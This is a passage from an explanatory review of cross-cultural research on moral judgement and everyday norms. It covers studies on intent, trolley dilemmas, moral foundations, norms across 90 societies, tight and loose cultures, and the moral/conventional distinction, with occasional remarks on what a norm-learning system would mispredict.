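Everyone in these studies had internet access, and few if any lived by hunting or herding. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Eight of the societies were small-scale, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

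Participants heard short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Participants then judged how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

In the ten societies taken together, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on the five-point scale were about 5 times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. Intent made the biggest difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but no significant overall difference among the Himba or on Yasawa. Even for poisoning a well, it mattered little or not at all to the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans.

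This does not directly contradict the finding that intention matters in all three trolley clusters. In the trolley cases the person always acts deliberately, and "intention" refers to whether the death is a means or a side effect. Barrett and colleagues compared deliberate acts with accidents, a distinction most Westerners would consider more basic. If even that distinction matters little in some places, a system should not assume that the one between means and side effects matters everywhere.

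People in every society judged hitting someone less harshly if the attacker was defending himself or needed to get past the victim to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also accepted insanity and honest mistakes as excuses, but people on Yasawa did not. The attacker's sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them was not an excuse in any society.

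In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the answers are comparable. He points out that the Yasawans gave nearly the same mild answer to every story about intent, and may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the right thing to do. The theft also takes place between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know each other. Other research on the island suggests that people there find it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

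In reply, Clark Barrett accepted that some or all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories, but defended the study as a trade-off, since researchers cannot both cover many societies and learn in depth why each one answers as it does. The effect of excuses is evidence against Sperber's explanation. If the Yasawans had always pointed to the middle, self-defence would have made no difference to their answers, but it did. Still, with only about 30 people per society, the study is better evidence that the weight given to intent varies than of how much weight any one society gives it.

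### Samples and translations

The trolley studies drew on different unrepresentative groups. About a third of the website's participants were young, college-educated men. The volunteers in the 45-country study had an average age of 26, about two-thirds were women, and many came from university participant pools. People in both groups disliked pushing the man, so that finding is unlikely to be a quirk of either one. But neither study provides much evidence about older people or people with little schooling.

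Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of their participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew this kind of dilemma. Excluding people for that reason may have disproportionately removed the educated, and strict attention checks may have removed people who found the text hard to follow. The effects of personal force and intention remained when the researchers included all participants.

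Translation is a problem even when teams are careful. In the 45-country study, translators put each text into the local language, others translated it back, and local laboratories then adjusted it for their participants. Even so, 19% of people in the Eastern cluster said the material was confusing, compared with 9% in the Western cluster. If the people who remained in the analysis were also more confused in the East, that confusion alone could weaken a subtle effect there.

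Comparing the order in which countries rank the dilemmas is less vulnerable to these problems than comparing their levels of approval. If people in one country tend to approve of things more readily, they will approve more of Switch, Loop and Footbridge alike. Their higher overall approval will look like a difference in moral outlook, but the order of the three dilemmas will stay the same. None of this shows that answers about trolleys predict judgements in ordinary life, which is one reason to study everyday norms too, as researchers have done in 90 societies.

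### Rankings of abstract values

Questionnaires about values avoid strange scenarios, but people answering them have to react to abstract words. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. For example, people who value power highly usually value universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, less.

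Schwartz found that most countries share an average ranking of values, with benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), universalism and self-direction near the top and power and stimulation near the bottom. This agreement is only about the priority of abstract aims, and does not show what people will do when helping a friend means breaking a rule.

According to moral foundations theory, cultures build different moralities from a small set of widely available moral intuitions. Its founders cite research on Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. The rule is local, but on this theory it draws on a concern with purity that people elsewhere also have.

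In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the MFQ-2, a new questionnaire for moral foundations theory. Its 36 statements cover six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Proportionality means that people should get what their effort or merit deserves. They tested the questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and politics.

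Before comparing countries, they had to check for *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers wherever they live. In a standard model, a country's average answer to a statement is

$$\text{average answer} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{average concern}$$

Here $\lambda$, the loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the concern, and $\tau$, the intercept, is the answer that people with a concern of zero would give. One statement in the questionnaire is that the human body should be treated like a temple. Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, but this phrase is a familiar religious saying in one of them. The intercept might be half a point higher there, and that country would score higher on the statement despite the equal concern for purity.

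Atari and colleagues accepted a foundation as comparable if at most 25% of its intercepts differed between countries. Care passed with 5.3% and loyalty with 24.6%. Purity failed with 39.5%, and the statement about the temple contributed most to that failure. Purity is therefore the most variable foundation in the sense that its questions work most differently from country to country. This makes national purity scores weak evidence about whether people's concern for purity itself varies more than their concern for care or loyalty.

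The older questionnaire had worse problems. Its developers reported that Eastern participants cared more than Western ones about loyalty and purity, but everyone in that comparison had answered in English on an American research website. Researchers later tested its short form in 27 countries and concluded that the scores were not comparable.

The links between values can also be local. In the United Arab Emirates, concern for equality correlated 0.47 with concern for proportionality, but in Belgium the correlation was near zero (−0.04). A system that learned in the Emirates to predict one concern from the other would do somewhat better than chance there, but not in Belgium.

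### Cooperation in 60 societies

Anthropologists have written about many societies that have never been surveyed by questionnaire. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used these records to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They searched the records of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one source says people admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated.

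| Behaviour | Share of societies with a positive judgement |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and taking revenge | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Bravery | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% |

The figures are low because the records contain nothing about many of these behaviours, so they are not evidence that people elsewhere disapprove. Societies with more pages in the archive had more of the seven behaviours recorded. Independent coders often disagreed about whether a passage contained a relevant judgement, especially in passages about dividing resources, but never about whether a judgement was positive or negative.

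This is strong evidence about direction, with some reservations. The coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and such phrases are hard to use in a negative sense. The theory also allows people to condemn one form of cooperation, such as loyalty among bank robbers, when it gets in the way of a more important one. Curry and colleagues similarly explain the thieves of Chuuk as a case where respect for toughness outweighed respect for property. This flexibility makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

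In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would falsify the theory. He also argues that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere care about sex and about how others treat the dead. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban point to moral rules that make cooperation harder, such as the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that could benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues reply that many sexual rules may turn out to serve cooperation, but agree that this remains to be shown. These objections mostly concern whether cooperation explains all of morality, so even if they are right, the narrower finding that people widely approve of the seven behaviours could still hold.

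The survey could not measure how strongly societies held their moral values or how they ranked them. The researchers had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, and that a duty of revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to group harmony elsewhere. The philosopher David Wong adds that people within a single tradition can also disagree. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should do what is right rather than follow his father when the two conflict.

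People's priorities also depend on their position in a situation. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then divided their joint earnings. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money by contribution, while the one who had done less thought an equal split was fairer. A system that learned what is fair from only one of them would mispredict the other's judgement, even if both grew up in the same town.

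## Everyday norms across societies, situations and decades

Everyone has to know everyday norms, such as whether it is all right to eat on a bus or laugh in a library. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) studied these norms in 90 societies. In their Global Study of Everyday Norms, 25,422 people rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The behaviours include talking, eating, crying, flirting and shouting in anger, and the situations include a job interview, a funeral, a library, a bus and a party.

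The researchers combined every behaviour with every situation, which gives 150 norms, some of them about unlikely events such as bargaining at a funeral. This let them separate the effects of the behaviour and the situation. To keep the survey short, they gave each participant a random selection of the combinations. A society's average for one norm comes from about 54 people, though sometimes from only one.

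### Why people object

People in two societies could give an act the same rating for different reasons. The researchers therefore asked some participants to pick the main problem that someone who disapproves of the act would have with it:

- The act is *inconsiderate*: it has bad consequences for other people.
- The act is *vulgar*: it is coarse, filthy or indecent.
- The act *lacks sense*: it does no good to the person who does it.

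Participants could also answer that nobody would disapprove, or that the problem was something else.

The researchers measured each society's general moral outlook with nine dilemmas. In one, someone must either cause another person pain or be disloyal to their own kin, and participants say which is right. The scale, which builds on moral foundations theory, contrasts concerns that protect individuals, such as care, with concerns that hold a group together, such as loyalty and purity. The researchers call a high score *individualistic morality*. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden and were much higher in societies that accept homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Some dilemmas worked differently in different societies, so small differences between countries mean little.

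To test whether the same acts raise the same concerns everywhere, the researchers split the societies into more and less individualistic halves. Across the 150 norms, the share of people choosing each concern correlated 0.96 between the halves for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. People generally agree, for example, that the problem with kissing in a job interview is vulgarity, and that reading a newspaper at the cinema lacks sense. These correlations are good evidence about large groups of societies but weaker evidence about any single society, because each norm received only about 326 answers about concerns worldwide, or roughly four per society.

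### Laughing in a library, at a party and at a funeral

Let $A_{xb}$ be the average rating, across all societies, of behaviour $b$ in situation $x$. The researchers' method amounts to splitting it into three parts:

$$A_{xb} = m + B_b + S_{xb}$$

Here $m$ is the average of all 150 ratings. $B_b$ is how far the behaviour's average over the ten situations lies above or below $m$, and $S_{xb}$ is how far its rating in this situation lies above or below the behaviour's average.

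For laughing out loud, $B_b$ is the same in every situation, but $S_{xb}$ should vary. It should be negative in a library, where people see laughing as inconsiderate; positive at a party, where it disturbs nobody; and negative at a funeral, where it may hurt the mourners. A system that has seen people laugh only at parties observes the sum of the three parts and cannot tell how much of that sum is due to the party.

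Whether a behavior is appropriate also depends on the behavior itself, not only on how strict the setting is. According to Kimmo Eriksson in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), people all over the world consider listening to music on headphones inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate on the street. Presumably, headphones bother no one in a strict setting like a library but would look odd or unfriendly at a relaxed party, where laughter is more appropriate than it is in a library.

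Whether people see an act as vulgar depends mostly on the act. The situation explains only 9% of the variation, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. A system that learns that an act is vulgar in one situation can therefore make a reasonable guess about others. To judge whether an act is inconsiderate, the system has to know where the act would take place and whom it would disturb.

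The concerns also predict the ratings. Across the 150 norms, $S_{xb}$ correlates −0.95 with the share of people who see the act as inconsiderate or senseless in that situation. But the correlation is partly built in. Participants could answer that nobody would disapprove, so an act that few people mind gets low shares for every concern.

Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, and societies put the 150 norms in much the same order. The choice of norms helps explain both results. The list runs from talking in a public park to shouting in anger at a funeral, so some very large differences between norms were certain to appear. The researchers also asked local collaborators to report any behaviour or situation that would not be relevant in their society. The list includes nothing about who eats first or whether to finish one's plate, the customs on which Korean, American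 and Afghan dinners differ.

### Stricter and more permissive societies

Societies agree on the order, but some are more permissive overall. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that individualistic morality accounts for 57% of the differences in overall permissiveness among 71 societies. Each point on the morality scale goes with a rating 0.28 higher, so the expected gap between Ethiopia and Sweden is about 0.9 on a rating scale that spans five points. A gap that size could move a borderline act from mildly inappropriate to mildly appropriate, but it would not make a very inappropriate act acceptable. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for national income and for similarities between societies that are neighbours or have related languages.

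More individualistic societies are generally more permissive, especially of vulgar acts, but less so of acts that are inconsiderate or lack sense. The university's summary describes this as possibly stricter norms against harming or disturbing others. But these differences between types of act are much smaller than the general tendency to be permissive. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves to a less individualistic society may find the norms somewhat stricter, though less so for inconsiderate acts.

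On this account, societies attach the same concerns to the same acts but give those concerns different weight, as in the example of the robot and the stove. A system that moved between societies could then keep what it had learned about which acts disturb people, and would need new data mainly on how much people in each society mind them.

Lack of sense is the exception, because its effect seems to come from how unusual an act is. People in individualistic societies rate uncommon acts more harshly. Once the researchers accounted for this, the link between individualistic morality and lack of sense almost disappeared.

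### Tight and loose cultures

The Global Study took its situations and most of its behaviours from *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011), a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations. Participants rated 12 behaviours in 15 situations. They also rated six statements about their country, such as that people there almost always comply with social norms. Their ratings of these statements gave each nation a score for tightness, or how strict its norms are. Ukraine was the loosest at 1.6 and Pakistan the tightest at 12.3, with the United States at 5.1. Tightness does not simply divide East from West, since Norway scored higher (9.5) than Japan (8.6).

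People in tighter nations accepted fewer behaviours in everyday situations. The correlation was 0.55, so people's general impression of how strict their country is only moderately predicted what they would accept on a bus or in a restaurant. Gelfand suggests that tightness develops where societies need strong coordination to survive threats. Tight nations had more natural disasters and more territorial conflict, and population density in 1500 was strongly correlated with tightness (0.77). These correlations cover at most 33 nations, and Gelfand notes that cause and effect probably run in both directions.

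Gelfand emphasises differences between nations and the Global Study emphasises similarities, but the results are compatible. As with the three trolley cases, societies can rank acts in the same order but differ in how much they approve of them overall. In Gelfand's data, differences between nations accounted for 31% of the variation in how permissive individuals were. That is a large share for a cross-cultural survey, and a system that ignored it would be too lenient in some countries and too strict in others. A single tightness score cannot show which acts a society is strict about, but the three concerns supply some of that detail.

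### Changes over twenty years

Gelfand's team collected its ratings between 2000 and 2003, and the Global Study repeated 12 of the behaviours in 10 of the situations in 2023 and 2024. The two surveys share 26 societies, of which 22 are in the main analysis. The changes, in points on the rating scale, were:

| Behaviour | Average change | Societies (of 22) where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
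| Listening on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Everyday norms changed little, despite the paper's title. The overall shift towards permissiveness was only 0.03 points, and people still disapprove of the acts they disapproved of twenty years earlier. Norms for particular behaviours changed more.

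The researchers correctly predicted that norms would become stricter for inconsiderate acts. They also predicted that norms would become more relaxed for vulgar acts, but in their statistical model these norms became stricter too. After seeing this result, they suggested that people may increasingly see vulgarity as harming others by offending them. The result is also uneven. The paper gives flirting and cursing as examples of vulgar acts that became less acceptable, but the average rating for cursing rose slightly.

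The pattern of change was very similar across the 22 societies, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out an effect of survey method. Every participant in the older survey rated every combination, while each participant in the newer one rated only some, and this difference could have shifted the answers in the same direction everywhere. It would not easily explain why ratings rose for crying and fell for flirting, so the changes for individual behaviours are more convincing than the overall shift. With only two surveys, it is also impossible to tell whether the changes were gradual or recent.

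Evidence from the United States goes back further. Gelfand compared the American ratings of how much each situation restricts behaviour with ratings published in 1974 and found a correlation of 0.92. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova later had Americans rate 37 behaviours to study change over 50 years, in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023). They theorise that norms shift according to how an act affects other people and the person doing it. This is an earlier version of the idea behind two of the three concerns.

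### What old data would get wrong

A system trained on the ratings from 2000–2003 would still get most everyday norms right. It would err mainly by being too strict about crying and headphones, and too lenient about arguing and flirting. These mistakes would matter most in borderline cases. A rise of 0.56 would make crying mildly acceptable in a situation where people once rated it −0.2, but would make no practical difference to an act that started at −2.

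Norms moved in the same direction almost everywhere, so adding old data from more countries would not reveal these mistakes. A small new survey in a few countries probably would, and it could help correct the system's predictions for other countries. It should also cover new behaviours. The Global Study, for example, had to add using a mobile phone to the older list.

These results are about mundane acts, so they don't justify trusting old data on contested questions. Attitudes to gender equality and personal autonomy have changed quite rapidly, according to Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*.

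### What to do when someone breaks a norm

That earlier study was mainly about how people should respond to someone who breaks a norm. It presented 22,863 people in 57 countries with ten scenarios, such as someone singing in a library or taking too much from a shared resource. Participants rated the act and four responses to it: making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding them in future, and doing nothing.

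Almost everywhere, the worse people considered an act, the more acceptable they found it to confront, avoid or gossip about the person who did it, and the less acceptable they found it to do nothing. People in 26 countries rated an angry remark as the most acceptable response, while people in the other 31 rated doing nothing highest. In Thailand, avoiding the person was the most acceptable of the three active responses.

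People in richer countries were less accepting of physical confrontation (a correlation of −0.67 with median income) and more accepting of gossip (0.58). People in tighter countries were more accepting of physical confrontation (0.50), but tightness was unrelated to acceptance of an angry remark. People in a given country preferred much the same responses whether someone had taken too much of a common resource or had merely behaved inappropriately for the setting. So a chatbot could reasonably assume that a user's neighbours will disapprove of headphones at a funeral wherever the user lives, but it would need information about local norms to advise on whether to say anything to the wearer.

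### Ratings and conduct

All of these studies asked people about imagined acts. Someone can sincerely rate cursing on a bus as inappropriate and still do it. The 57-country study partly addresses this by also asking participants how often they confront, avoid or gossip about people who behave inappropriately. In countries where people approved more of a response, they also reported using it more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. But these are self-reports from the same questionnaire, and a correlation between national averages does not show that the individuals who approve of gossip are the ones who gossip.

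The Global Study asked how common each act is. Acts that seemed more common received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.84. This could mean that people follow the norms, or that they infer what is acceptable from what they think others do. Testing either explanation requires counting how often the acts really happen.

People may not know what drives their own ratings. Participants in the Global Study said how much each concern matters to them, and the researchers compared these answers with how much each concern affected ratings in each society. The correlation was 0.84 for inconsiderateness, but only 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lack of sense. A system that asked people how much weight to give each concern would get a useful answer for inconsiderateness, but for vulgarity and lack of sense it would do better to infer the weights from judgements of particular acts.

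## Whether people apply their own rules to other places and times

The surveys of everyday norms asked people what is acceptable in their own society. In other experiments, people judge whether an act they condemn at home would also be wrong abroad, in the past, or with official permission. Most of these experiments build on the *moral/conventional task*, which the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and collaborators including Larry Nucci introduced in the 1970s.

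### Hitting a child and wearing pyjamas to school

Turiel disagreed with Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that young children see every rule as something adults impose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he borrowed two marks of a moral judgement from philosophers: it applies to everyone in similar circumstances, and no institution can cancel it. He turned these into questions that a small child can answer. An interviewer describes a short scene and asks:

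1. Is it wrong?
2. Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if the school had no rule against it?
3. Would it be wrong in another school or country, or at another time?
4. Why is it wrong?

A typical four-year-old says that hitting another child for no reason is wrong, would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and would be wrong in another country too, because it hurts. The same four-year-old says that coming to school in pyjamas is wrong, but would be fine if the teacher allowed it and fine at a school somewhere else, because it is only against the rules here. Turiel classifies the first set of answers as moral and the second as conventional. The child's reasons do not affect the classification, but they test his theory that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights.

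In many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, children answered much as Turiel predicted, most of them by age four. Researchers found the same pattern among children of several nationalities and religions.

People who think that no authority could change a rule do not always apply it to other groups or places. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that no authority could change certain religious rules, but did not apply those rules to everyone. American college students said that it would be wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it, but not necessarily wrong in other countries.

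Asking children whether an authority could permit an act may not separate harm from breaches of convention as well as the early studies suggested. In *No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026), 62 American four-year-olds rated harmful acts, such as hitting and pushing, as worse than breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The researchers then asked 30 of the children whether the acts they had called bad would be okay if their teacher allowed them. The children said "not okay" for 70% of the harmful acts and 64% of the breaches of convention, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier study by the same group had a similar result. A sample of 30 could miss a modest difference, but it is less likely to miss one as large as the early studies reported.

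The recent study *How parents leverage guilt and pride* compared adolescents in Hong Kong and the United States and found that both groups distinguished moral, conventional, prudential and personal matters. However, it measured when parents make their children feel guilty or proud, so it supports the categories but doesn't show whether the adolescents think any rule applies in other places and times.

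### Offensive acts that hurt nobody

In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues argued that Turiel's account does not fit every culture. Orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar judged it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week and treated this as a moral matter, although the act seems to hurt nobody. Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indians did see a victim, because they believed fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. On this view, both groups object to hurting others but disagree about which acts are hurtful.

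Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, tested this with stories about offensive but harmless acts, and asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt. In one story, a woman cuts up her old flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the wealthier south. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children from a well-off group, and the same numbers from a poor one. The well-off adults were university students.

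To find out how far participants applied their judgements, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do the act and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. People who called one of the customs bad were *universalising* their judgement. The average rates for the offensive stories were:

| | Well-off adults | Poor adults | Well-off children | Poor children |
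|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 26% | 70% | 82% | 93% |
| Porto Alegre | 29% | 64% | 58% | 86% |
| Philadelphia | 14% | 63% | 25% | 72% |

Among adults, class mattered much more than city. The classes differed by 35 to 49 percentage points, while adults of the same class differed by at most 15 points between cities. In Philadelphia, all the well-off participants were white and all the poor ones were Black, but race cannot explain the similar gap in Porto Alegre, where everyone was white. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only answers from people who had said that nobody was hurt and seeing the act would bother them. Children universalised more than adults, even though the interviewers had first taught them that it is fine for some customs to differ.

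Researchers closer to Turiel's view object that Haidt and colleagues never asked about authority and relied partly on whether someone should stop or punish the person. Turiel's group rejects that criterion because people also punish breaches of convention. These objections matter for deciding which judgements are "moral" in Turiel's sense, but less for finding out how far people apply a rule, since the question about two countries measures that fairly directly.

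A more serious objection is that people may see harm in acts that researchers consider harmless. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment about spitting at dinner, 71% of participants said the spitting negatively affected the other guests, and those participants were more likely to call it wrong even with the hosts' permission. Royzman (2011) reports that perceived harm was also the best predictor of whether people moralised incest between siblings. But in studies by Berniūnas and colleagues in 2016 and 2020, which asked about harm and used questions close to Turiel's, participants still gave moral answers about many acts they had called harmless. So perceived harm probably explains only some of these judgements.

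Turiel's own group found a similar case in 1991. Many American students said that incest was wrong in every country, whatever the law, but usually did not justify this by appealing to harm. Turiel and his co-authors chose not to call such judgements moral, and reserved the word for clearer cases of harm, unfairness and violated rights. This choice of terminology does not change the finding that the students applied their rule to every country.

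### Harmful acts that people excuse

If people universalise some rules about harmless acts, they may also treat some harmful acts as matters of convention. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) pointed out that earlier studies had asked only about schoolyard harms, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They asked 1,635 people online about a wider range of cases. Each person judged two versions of one case, which differed in when or where the act took place or in whether an authority had forbidden it.

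Permission made a large difference. When the Pentagon had not forbidden it, 58% of participants accepted a sergeant physically abusing commandos during a training exercise, compared with 9% when it had. The figures were 44% and 5% for a teacher spanking a disruptive pupil, and 14% and 4% even for pulling hair.

Time and place mattered too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Many participants thought it was OK for an officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. However, the older version also included the details that no law forbade whipping and that almost everyone approved of it, so the difference could be due to the law and opinion of the period rather than the passage of time. Slavery was acceptable to 11% of participants in ancient Greece and Rome and to 7% in the American South, but the two systems of slavery differed in more than time and place. In most of the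 cases, people's answers also depended on which version they saw first.

Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza criticised the study in 2009. Piazza and Sousa recall in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (2016) that one of their main objections was that many participants thought the harm was justified as training or punishment. If the Pentagon allows rough training, people may infer that the training prepares soldiers for capture. The permission would then change their beliefs about the facts but not their objection to unjust harm. Piazza and Sousa therefore defend a narrower version of Turiel's hypothesis, in which people apply their objections to harm universally when they see the harm as unjust.

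### Seven harmful acts in seven societies

Holbrook then worked with researchers on the other side of the debate on a study that largely avoids this problem, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015). The team wrote seven stories about harm with no obvious excuse, in which a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, hits a friend who hurt him by accident, cheats a stranger in a market, spreads a false rumour about a rival, bribes a witness so that an innocent person is punished, or rapes a woman he does not know.

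The researchers interviewed 237 adults, 30 to 49 from each of seven societies. Five of the societies were small-scale: the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Melanesia and villagers on Yasawa in Fiji. The others were the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa and urban California. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society. The main analysis covered only acts that the participant had first rated bad or extremely bad, about 95% of them.

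Three theories make different predictions here:

- On Turiel's account, the ratings should not change.
- Fessler and colleagues expected them to soften. Condemning someone takes time and can start a conflict, while the benefits, such as a good reputation and protection from similar treatment, come mostly from people nearby. They call this hypothesis *moral parochialism*.
- Construal Level Theory holds that people think about distant events more abstractly, and so more in terms of moral principles. It predicts that distant acts should seem worse.

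In all seven societies, participants judged the acts less harshly on average when they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed non-significant trends in the same direction. The changes were largest in Storozhnitsa and smallest on Yasawa, with California in between. These results count against Construal Level Theory, but whether they refute Turiel depends on how many people softened their judgments and by how much.

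### Did most people soften their judgements?

An average can fall because a minority of people change their answers a lot, so Piazza and Sousa counted the answers. This table shows the percentage of answers that were still "bad" or "extremely bad", with the percentage that did not soften at all in brackets.

| | Authority approves | Long ago | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 88 (69) | 77 (59) | 84 (67) |
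| Shuar | 94 (80) | 92 (78) | 92 (75) |
| Karo Batak | 96 (70) | 91 (67) | 91 (63) |
| Storozhnitsa | 98 (69) | 89 (56) | 88 (57) |
| Sursurunga | 96 (83) | 97 (81) | 98 (82) |
| Yasawa | 87 (75) | 86 (75) | 83 (73) |
| California | 86 (81) | 90 (81) | 89 (80) |

In every society, even Storozhnitsa, most answers did not soften. Piazza and Sousa argue that what a minority does cannot support a claim about how human moral judgement evolved. They also doubt that a change from "extremely bad" to "bad" means much. Among the answers that stayed on the bad side of the scale, 16% moved that way, but 10% moved from "bad" to "extremely bad".

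Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, reply that they expected people to find distant wrongs less troubling, not acceptable. If the changes were random, about as many people should have become harsher as became more lenient. Averaged across the societies, the share who became more lenient was more than four times the share who became harsher when an authority approved of the act, more than nine times when it was long ago, and more than 11 times when it was far away. They also repeated the analysis with only two categories, bad and not bad, and still found support for their hypothesis in six of the seven societies.

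Piazza and Sousa's comparison of 16% with 10% leaves out the answers that changed to "not bad", all of which had softened. With those included, their percentages imply that roughly a quarter of all answers softened and about 9% hardened. This imbalance is smaller than the one in the reply but still hard to explain as noise. People tend to soften their judgments, but about nine answers in ten were still "bad". Neither result is strong evidence about evolution, because people could also learn from those around them to care less about distant events.

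In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. They left out the story about rape, varied the order of the follow-up questions and used a nine-point scale, where 1 means "extremely bad" and 5 means "neither good nor bad". The average rating in Los Angeles rose from 1.98 to 2.43 when local leaders approved, 2.31 when the act was long ago and 2.23 when it was far away. In Seoul it rose from 2.01 to 2.38, 2.64 and 2.61 in the same three cases. All six increases are statistically significant, but every average stayed closer to "extremely bad" than to neutral.

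Holbrook and colleagues think it unlikely that participants softened their judgments because they imagined excuses for people in other places and times. If they had, those who blamed the acts more on the situation should have been more lenient, but the researchers found no consistent correlation in either city. People in Seoul blamed the situation far more than people in Los Angeles did, averaging 7.06 against 3.40 on another nine-point scale. They did soften more for distance and time, though not for the approval of local leaders. Each sample consists of passers-by in a single large city, so the difference in softening may not hold for the two countries.

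### What the answers measure

The question about distant acts has two possible meanings. Someone who hears about a man beating his wife in a faraway society may give her own verdict, or she may say how bad people there would think it was. Fessler and colleagues say they cannot rule out the second reading, but they give two reasons for doubting it. People often romanticise the past, so participants who were reporting the opinions of the time should have described old wrongs as worse. And participants who were imagining the views of people in a distant society should have imagined them as equally lenient about everything, but participants' judgments softened more for some acts than for others.

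Neither reason is very strong. A person can admire the past in general and still believe that people then tolerated wife-beating. She can also expect a distant society to be lenient about violence in marriage and strict about theft.

The wording of the question matters too. In the Brazilian and American study, one story was about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, a very clear case of what Turiel calls a moral violation. Half of the students in Recife and a third of those in Philadelphia did not universalise their judgement of it. This is probably because a question about the "customs" of foreign countries made them reluctant to criticise, not because they thought hurting children is fine abroad. Piazza and Sousa raise a similar problem with the question about authority, since participants may infer that a leader who approves of an act knows something about it that they do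 not.

The task therefore roughly measures how willing people are to apply a judgement beyond their own setting, but it does not sort rules cleanly into two kinds. The result depends on the act, the person and the wording.

### Whether people elsewhere agree

When people say an act would be wrong in another country too, that is poor evidence that people in that country agree. Haidt and colleagues told participants that people in one of the two countries often do the act, so anyone who called that custom bad was condemning people who apparently saw little wrong with it. Some participants were also wrong about how widely others shared their rules. Of the poor children in Recife, 87% universalised the rule about wearing a school uniform, compared with 3% of the well-off children in Philadelphia. A system that used the Recife children's answers to predict views in other countries would have been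 badly wrong about Philadelphia.

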